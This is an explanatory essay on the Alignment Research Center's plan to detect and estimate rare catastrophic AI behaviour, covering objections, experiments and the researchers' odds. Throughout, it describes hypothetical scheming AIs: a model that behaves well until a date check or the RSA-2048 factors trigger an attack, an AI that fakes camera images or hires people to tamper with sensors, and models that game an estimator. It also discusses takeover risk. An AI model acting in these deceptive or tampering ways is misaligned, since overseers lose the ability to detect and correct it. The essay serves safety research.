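The explanation no longer has to include the countless unimportant details. They have no structure to record, so the estimator handles them by calculating for longer. Because ARC learns π to describe the whole model, nobody has to decide in advance which behaviors to explain.

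If this works, it answers the capacity objection for the model's own computation. It also answers Matolcsi's point about scheming, since the model learned the machinery for scheming and π has to include everything the model learned, whether or not it helps performance. But the method does not exist yet, and the ARC commenter acknowledged that the change makes the agenda look far more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. Nobody has defended Matolcsi's side against this answer. The only reply, apparently from Matolcsi himself, was a friendly note that he was no longer close enough to the work to engage.

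ARC would address the objections about the outside world at a later stage. It would learn facts about the environment separately, such as "the calculator gives accurate results," using ordinary machine learning, and then take them as given while explaining the model. The explanation would then include the real cause of the AI's success, which addresses Matolcsi's question about what ARC is explaining. A capacity problem remains, because someone has to decide which facts about the data to learn. The commenter proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the model's error in training, because that should cover at least everything the model could have learned from the same data.

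He would keep "the model is nice" off the list by preferring simple facts. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of the model's parameters. The fact that this particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so no sensible learner would adopt it as a basic fact about the data. This answer is better than the one ARC had in 2025 because it does not need a sharp line. It has not been tested, though, and the commenter wants to explain networks in purely computational settings first.

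In the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, Winer argues that the data can be treated more leniently than the model, so it is acceptable to learn about the data from samples. Gradient descent has shaped the model's parameters to look good to people and perhaps to fool them, he writes, while nothing has done this to the parameters of nature. In his simplest example, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known width and an unknown center. One estimates the center from the samples and then calculates the model's average output over the whole curve. The error shrinks with the number of samples at the same rate as it would from running the model on each one, but it starts out smaller. The argument is weaker when some of the data comes from other AIs or from people trying to manipulate the model, because they may have shaped it to mislead.

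The 2026 reply agrees with Matolcsi about the case of an AI that builds another AI. ARC offers no guarantee that an aligned AI will manage to align its successors, and hopes only to give it good techniques. The reply does not address the case of hired people.

### Telling a theft from an unusual rescue

Mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to flag cases where the cameras show the diamond for a different reason than usual. Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends in a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in the training data. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond drops back into place. The diamond is safe, but for an unusual reason, so a detector that compares reasons will probably raise an alarm.

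Matolcsi's colleagues agreed that such false alarms would happen but thought only something outlandish would cause one. He suspected that an unfamiliar kind of drill would be enough. He was not sure they really disagreed, because nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

ARC's proposed solution relies on sensor tampering being fragile. If someone deletes half the actions of an AI that honestly guards the vault, the door might stay unlocked and the robber might take the diamond, but then every camera shows an empty vault. If someone deletes half the actions of an AI that is faking the pictures, one camera might show a diamond while another shows none. So one could use the model that predicts the camera images to predict what they would show after many different deletions, and treat any disagreement between cameras as a sign of tampering.

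Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever. He supports similar experiments that add noise to a model's internal activity, which people sometimes call getting the AI drunk. But he couldn't see why they would need heuristic explanations, and he found the following weaknesses in the proposal:

- A plan with n actions has 2ⁿ possible subsets. He expects that an efficient search could get around this.
- An AI could hire people to do the tampering. Half of a hiring plan would probably produce either a complete fake or none at all, so the cameras would still agree.
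- A robber might tamper with the cameras too. If an honest AI protects both the diamond and the cameras, deleting half its actions leaves some of the cameras to the robber. The pictures then disagree, and the detector blames the honest AI. ARC had no solution to this.

In the case of the hired people, ARC might delete steps of the explanation, such as "they will also tamper with the second camera", instead of actions. Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An honest AI's success also depends on steps like "gravity is constant", and he had no idea whether the predicted pictures would still agree if that step were deleted.

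He had a separate doubt about catching a model that waits to attack, like Xu's AI with its daily date check. A scheming model may always act for the same reason, to gain power in the long run, so whether its reason has changed on day 50 depends on how one describes it. If the description is detailed enough to include the date check, the detector will also flag a new kind of drill. If it is broad enough to ignore the drill, the detector may miss the attack. ARC needs a level of description that distinguishes the attack from the drill, and nobody has shown that one exists.

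An early ARC post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, divided the plan into three steps: formalizing heuristic arguments, finding specific enough explanations, and checking whether a given instance of a behavior happened because of the explanation (anomaly detection). ARC called the second step the natural candidate for the main technical risk and expressed some confidence about the other two. In June 2026, Winer wrote that nobody had turned the hope for anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture. He did not think anyone at ARC could spell out the method, although many of his colleagues remained optimistic. He lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan, which therefore relies mainly on estimating how likely rare catastrophes are.

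### Estimates lost in the noise

Matolcsi's third post, *Low Probability Estimation*, supposes that we can run a model 10,000 times and want to know the probability of something much rarer than 1 in 10,000. Say the model turns catastrophic when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each of these properties appears twice in the 10,000 samples. If they are independent, the chance of all three together is (2/10,000)³, or about 8 in a trillion. If the same two prompts tend to have all three, it is closer to 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. How the properties are related is a fact about the world, so it may not be possible to work it out from the model's weights. ARC's position was that its estimates only have to reflect whatever the model has learned about the relationship. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but says a model probably hasn't learned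 how often some odd prompt will make it misbehave, so such estimates would not be much use for predicting ordinary misbehavior.

If training uses the estimated probability of catastrophe only as a number to reduce, the estimate need not match the real frequency, as long as reducing it makes the model safer. An adversary would look for kinds of input on which the estimate is high, and training would lower it there. Matolcsi thinks simpler versions of this are promising. But the adversary would have to describe a whole class of realistic inputs without being able to point to a single one that causes trouble, which he expects to be very hard.

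Even a perfect estimate of the risk might not help in training. In an old example of Christiano's, an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody is known to have factored. When someone eventually factors it, the AI attacks. Until then, testers can include the factors only by luck. If the test inputs contain random primes of the right size, the chance of hitting a correct factor is around 10⁻³⁰⁵, and so is the estimated risk. Training changes the weights in proportion to how much each change would improve the total score. An improvement that small is far smaller than the random differences between batches of examples, so the plan to attack survives. Matolcsi describes this as the signal being lost in the noise, and says ARC accepted that it would need a more sophisticated method but had not proposed one. Hilton named this problem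 as one of the three objections that worried him most, along with false alarms and empirical regularities.

The test ARC adopted in 2025, which requires an estimator to match the accuracy of random sampling, does not solve the problem either. Suppose an event's true probability is one in a million and the budget is 10,000 runs. Sampling has an average squared error of about 10⁻⁶ divided by 10⁴, or 10⁻¹⁰. A program that always answers "zero" has a squared error of 10⁻¹², so it beats sampling even though it is useless for safety. For rare events, ARC's estimators would have to do far better than the test requires, as ARC expects them to do on highly structured networks.

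Matolcsi's biggest doubt is whether anyone can make such estimates. His example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least a hundred words and ends with a threat to kill the user. He thinks this is clearly impossible to estimate reliably because there are so many unlikely routes to that ending. ARC's 2026 position implies the opposite, because the random words and the model together form a purely computational system. If ChatGPT can also search the web, the question falls under the unsolved problem of real-world data.

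People at ARC had usually replied that the estimate only has to be as good as what the model knows, or what gradient descent knows. Matolcsi starts to explain the second version in his post, then stops and admits that he was repeating words he only half remembered. If the phrase refers to the model's own guess about when its signal to attack will come, he thinks ARC again faces its original problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

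### What to ask, and whether a model could cheat

All of this assumes that someone can define a catastrophe. One reader of *Returning to ARC* saw alignment as a relation between a model and people's intentions, and so doubted that the model's internals could show whether it was aligned. Following an instruction to the letter can be helpful, negligent or manipulative, depending on facts outside both the instruction and the model. Similarly, a complete account of an employee's brain would not show whether the employee did what a manager wanted, because that also depends on the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, and who else the result affected. The reader accepted that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about narrower questions, such as whether a system opened files it had no permission to read.

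In ARC's overview, Winer largely concedes the point. He writes that ARC needs a mathematically defined function that scores outcomes, even if it is too slow to use, and he calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. His preferred approach is an AI that keeps its user safe, helps the user learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's future judgment. The AI would have to improve the world according to that judgment without influencing that judgment, which he regards as a separate technical problem. He expects it will be years before ARC can test methods for this.

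Christiano divides the work by how well the question can be defined. ARC is currently explaining computations, which can be defined exactly. A second phase will deal with things people can observe, which are fairly easy to define. Hidden things, such as the diamond itself rather than its picture, are harder. He would like to define a hidden thing as whatever causes the regularities that people observe, and he has some ideas about why this should work, but he calls them "far from a complete story". The objection therefore does not apply to ARC's present work, but it limits what success in that work would achieve, because an estimator can only be used on a question that someone has defined.

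Another reader asked why a model that had learned to game behavioral tests would not also learn to game the explanation. Christiano answered that a deceptive model can act exactly like an honest one throughout training, so no score based on behavior can tell them apart. He said a score based on the model's mechanism can penalize a way of thinking that would lead to bad behavior later. He would still evaluate any such method against the worst case, in which a schemer is trying to score well so that it can take over, and check that the method catches it.

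This explains why the explanation should be harder to game, but it doesn't rule out gaming. Training against an estimate rewards any change to the weights that lowers the estimate, including changes that only make the estimate wrong. Matolcsi had raised the same danger about rare catastrophes. Christiano's answer therefore depends on π capturing everything the model learns, including whatever it learns in response to the estimator.

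## What the experiments show and what odds the researchers give

Much of the argument so far has been about methods that nobody has built, but ARC has built simpler ones and tested them against random sampling. An early test, in 2024, involved estimating how often a language model will produce a very rare output, which is the problem behind Matolcsi's biggest doubt.

### Rare outputs in small language models

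In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a particular token (a word or piece of a word) would be a model's top choice to come next. They used three small transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random strings of tokens from eight sources, such as English words, Spanish words and Python code. To get the true frequencies, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion strings from each source and picked tokens that were the top choice between once in 100,000 strings and once in a billion. Each estimation method got only about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

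They compared two approaches. One was importance sampling, which looks for inputs that make the rare output likely, samples them more often, and corrects for the oversampling. One version adjusts the odds of each token separately. Another takes a random walk through whole strings, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of a rare output without any examples of it. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and estimates how often that activity would reach the region where the model picks the target token. The better version uses the presumption of independence. It splits the activity into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so the first part from any run can be paired with the second part from any other. Pairing 65,000 runs this way gives more than four billion artificial samples.

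If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the loss is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A perfect estimate has a loss of 0, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The table gives the average loss over the eight sources, after Wu and Hilton fitted a simple correction to each method's outputs. The best constant guess represents plain sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
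|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation from a bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation assuming independence | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

On the four-layer model, the independence method cut the loss of a constant guess by about 18 percent, while the best importance sampling method cut it by 44 percent. The independence method's advantage over guessing shrank as the models got deeper, though three small models are weak evidence of a trend. Giving the method many more runs reduced its loss at first, but the loss leveled off above importance sampling's. Wu and Hilton concluded that the independence assumption itself was poor.

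Matolcsi counts the study as a negative result for ARC. The method that came out of ARC's theory performed worse than searching for bad inputs, which was already a standard idea.

Wu and Hilton still wanted to pursue methods like theirs because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a bad input. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a thoroughly scrambled version of it. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is hopeless, but estimating the chance of that hash is easy if the outputs are treated as random. They also point out that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do. These are good reasons to want another method, but the experiment gave little sign that theirs would come to perform as well as importance sampling.

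A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), reports problems with both approaches. Importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so it estimates their probability as zero. The independence method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because parts of a model's activity can be uncorrelated without being independent.

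### Beating sampling on random networks

According to the summary of Hilton's talk *Low Probability Estimation*, ARC then moved to simpler networks with random weights, where it could test its matching sampling principle.

The work began with a geometry problem, estimating how likely a random point is to lie on the positive side of every direction in a random set. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes an algorithm for this problem that competes with sampling. The algorithm adds one direction at a time and keeps a polynomial approximation of the region so far. ARC extended it to a few related problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true.

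The most developed result concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple function to each sum, usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, the weights are random but known, and the inputs come from a bell curve. The task is to estimate the average output of that particular network without running it.

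ARC's method carries a statistical summary of the numbers from layer to layer. The summary is a list of cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones measure how much each number varies and how pairs of numbers vary together. Cumulants of third order and above are zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far the numbers depart from one. The calculation goes like this:

1. Start with the inputs, which are independent and each have average 0 and variance 1.
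2. Use the weights to calculate how the cumulants change when a layer adds up its inputs.
3. Approximate how ReLU changes them. For example, if a number follows a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1, its average after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4.
4. Repeat for each layer and read off the averages at the end.

Tracking cumulants up to order K leaves a squared error of roughly 1/nᴷ in a network with n neurons per layer. To reach a squared error of ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² steps each, or n²/ε² steps in total. The best version of ARC's method needs about n/ε² steps, which is n times fewer. ARC proved this for networks of fixed depth and for small enough ε, with polynomial activations in place of ReLU.

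The experiments used ReLU networks 256 neurons wide. ARC's best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. ARC's code often runs slower than sampling because ARC made no serious effort to optimize it.

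Without two technical corrections, the error did not shrink as the networks got wider. ARC had published the basic idea in 2022, but it says it found the corrections only because it had made beating sampling its goal. This is some evidence that the 2025 change of direction was a good one.

The method had an even bigger advantage on rare events. ARC changed the last step to report whether a number was above 3, and compared its method with sampling that used 5,695 runs. With similar compute, ARC's method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error of under 30 percent, while the sampled runs would almost never include such an event. Here, unlike in the language models, low-order statistics accurately described what the network was doing.

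ARC also trained a small network to imitate a random one by adjusting its weights to lower a calculated estimate of the error. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates are reliable only for random networks and the small network stopped being random as it learned.

Random networks are the easy case because each neuron in a wide one adds up many small, unrelated contributions, so the sum is close to a bell curve and a few low-order corrections are enough. Training selects weights for their combined effect, so a high-order cumulant that ARC's method would ignore may matter a great deal. The estimator would need advice about which high-order cumulants to track.

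ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts random, so if ARC can handle a random network and update its advice after each training step, it can handle the finished network. ARC expects the update to be much harder.

By late 2025, ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer are trained. The advice for such a network lists the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates it, and ARC believed it could learn them during training. Turning these coefficients into an estimate requires adding up an infinite series. ARC could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and was still looking for a faster method for layers that were large but not enormous.

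### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC opened a public contest to improve its method for random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that ARC's existing methods "break down as the depth grows" and that ARC was very confident people could improve them. ARC encouraged contestants to use AI models, partly to see how much of this research AI could do.

AIcrowd, the competition platform that ran the contest with ARC, set a budget of about 34 billion operations for each network with eight hidden layers, roughly enough to run the network 32,000 times. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, and the score rewarded accuracy and staying under the budget.

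The leading entries in the warm-up round appear to have combined variants of ARC's own third-order method with neural networks that took the method's estimates as inputs. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* announced the next round, for which ARC raised the depth to 32 hidden layers. ARC expected its method to do badly at that depth.

That round is hard to learn from because most contestants did not publish their methods. *A technique census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is a contestant's survey of the methods that were published. It cites a write-up whose author looked through 1,405 graded submissions. Of these, 864 scored better than the author's own, and nearly all were undocumented. AIcrowd planned to rank the final entries on new networks, with $100,000 in prizes, and to announce the results on October 1, 2026.

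Some contestants would have preferred trained networks. ARC replied that people could spend a lot of compute in advance fitting a predictor to whatever kind of trained network the contest used, and that a mechanistic method would struggle to beat that predictor. It also argued that trained networks have all the mess of random ones plus learned structure, so interpretability researchers who skip the random case are often unsure whether they left out the important part. Starting with random networks is reasonable, but even a very good winning entry would leave open how to extend the method to trained ones.

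### Tiny trained networks

ARC has also studied very small trained networks. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For ARC, explaining one of these networks means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights.

ARC judges such an estimate by comparing it with sampling or by a stricter test called surprise accounting. This test adds up, in bits, the assumptions and checks an explanation requires and whatever it still leaves unexplained. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the amount of selection that went into training it.

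The network with 10 parameters reads two numbers and picks the smaller, but it is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. Its choice depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers and the coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in different regions of the plane. If the coefficients were equal, the network would always be right. In two of the regions they differ by about one part in 2,000, which leaves a thin wedge where the network picks the wrong number. The error rate calculated from the size of the wedge matches the measured rate. The checks add up to around 40 bits of surprise, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the selection in training.

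A network with 32 parameters correctly picks the second-largest of three numbers 98.5 percent of the time. Checking every region separately would no longer count as a good explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. The resulting estimate roughly matches the one from sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less understands the network.

The next network ARC studied closely has 432 parameters. It reads ten numbers one at a time, keeps track of them with 16 neurons, and finds the second-largest 95.3 percent of the time. ARC found that some neurons track the largest number seen so far with one number left out. This helps because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC also built a 22-neuron network by hand that uses this trick for all ten positions and is right 99 percent of the time.

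But this does not explain the 95.3 percent. Most of the other 11 neurons are too densely connected for the same analysis, and ARC had no way to track the errors its approximations introduced. ARC said that matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough and challenged others to do it.

Readers on LessWrong made some progress. One found a formula that closely fits the activity of four neurons. Another worked out how the network's behavior depends on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. Someone replied by asking the second reader to use this to estimate the network's accuracy, deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Most people would call such an account an explanation, but it can still fall short of ARC's definition.

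In August 2026, in the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that ARC "can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He did not think any approach in mechanistic interpretability could explain them either. ARC wants a method that scales as well as training does, and he said it is prepared to give up on any that doesn't.

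The 432-parameter network is evidence against Christiano's riskier bet, that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Training found this network, but ARC's researchers failed to explain it despite substantial effort. However, they worked largely by hand, and the bet is about using gradient descent to search for explanations, which nobody yet knows how to set up.

### The odds

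In 2022, ARC named finding explanations as its main technical risk. In 2025, Matolcsi reported that people at ARC usually gave the agenda a 10 to 20 percent chance of success. His own estimate was near zero.

Christiano's figure in August 2026 was about 10 percent. It covers ARC's most ambitious goals, which he spells out in a footnote:

- ARC can find explanations for the behavior of trained models automatically and efficiently.
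- The methods also work for models trained on real-world data, by separating what has to be learned about the environment from the computation that ARC wants to explain.
- The explanations give estimates as good as ARC is aiming for. This includes answers to questions that are out of reach for sampling but should be easy for anyone who understood the model.

All of this has to happen before broadly superhuman AI makes human researchers obsolete, so the 10 percent depends on speed as well as on whether the idea is right. The estimate does not cover defining what counts as a catastrophe or getting AI companies to use the method. It may not be an estimate of quite the same thing as the 10 to 20 percent that Matolcsi reported.

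Christiano thinks the no-coincidence principle is very likely true, but he gives the riskier bet less than even odds. The gap between those odds and 10 percent presumably reflects the difficulty of real-world data and the shortage of time.

His case for working on something that will probably fail starts with his estimate of a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He sorts most current research into shaping how models generalize from training, preventing harmful behavior, and detecting misalignment. He expects methods within the first two groups to fail together. For example, if very capable models always learn to do whatever training rewards, adjusting the details of training won't help. Detection can reveal a problem without providing a way to fix it.

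In that situation people might gain months or years by slowing down, but he expects that time to be chaotic, with too little human attention to start an ambitious project from scratch. So he would like some of the thinking done now.

He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by "a couple percent". His example is a fall from 20 percent to 19.6 percent, which is 0.4 percentage points, or 2 percent of the original risk. He doesn't show the calculation, but the figure would follow if ARC's work made success four percentage points more likely and success halved the risk. The result depends heavily on numbers like these, which nobody can measure. He adds that if every safety project of similar size were as promising, some would succeed and the total risk would be much lower.

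One commenter objected to the phrase "existing methods", arguing that today's models are already not aligned, so it makes no sense to ask whether the methods that produced them will scale. Christiano answered that by "break down" he means that developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He thinks existing systems won't take over and that developers could push existing methods much harder than they do.

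The commenter replied that most of what people call alignment work is reinforcement learning on tasks vaguely associated with good behavior, and that models from different companies had recently caused security incidents at similar rates despite the companies' very different investments in alignment. The commenter saw no technique in use that had a chance of scaling further. Christiano said he does count adjusting the training tasks as an existing method, along with simple monitoring, and rates its chances higher.

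If the commenter is right, existing methods are more likely to fail than Christiano thinks, which makes a backup more valuable. Christiano raised a better argument against joining ARC. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but that developers will apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover. In that case, a researcher might do more good by helping developers apply them well.

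ARC is now making a specific bet that evidence can refute, so he also sees a significant probability that, if it is on the wrong track, it will find out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027. Much of ARC's work now has a numerical score, so AI models can increasingly help with it, and he is hiring someone to automate as much of it as possible.

In November 2026 Christiano told Patel that there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. In that case, ARC would have to finish in about the time Christiano allows for finding out whether it has failed. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AIs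 will work out a solution along the way.
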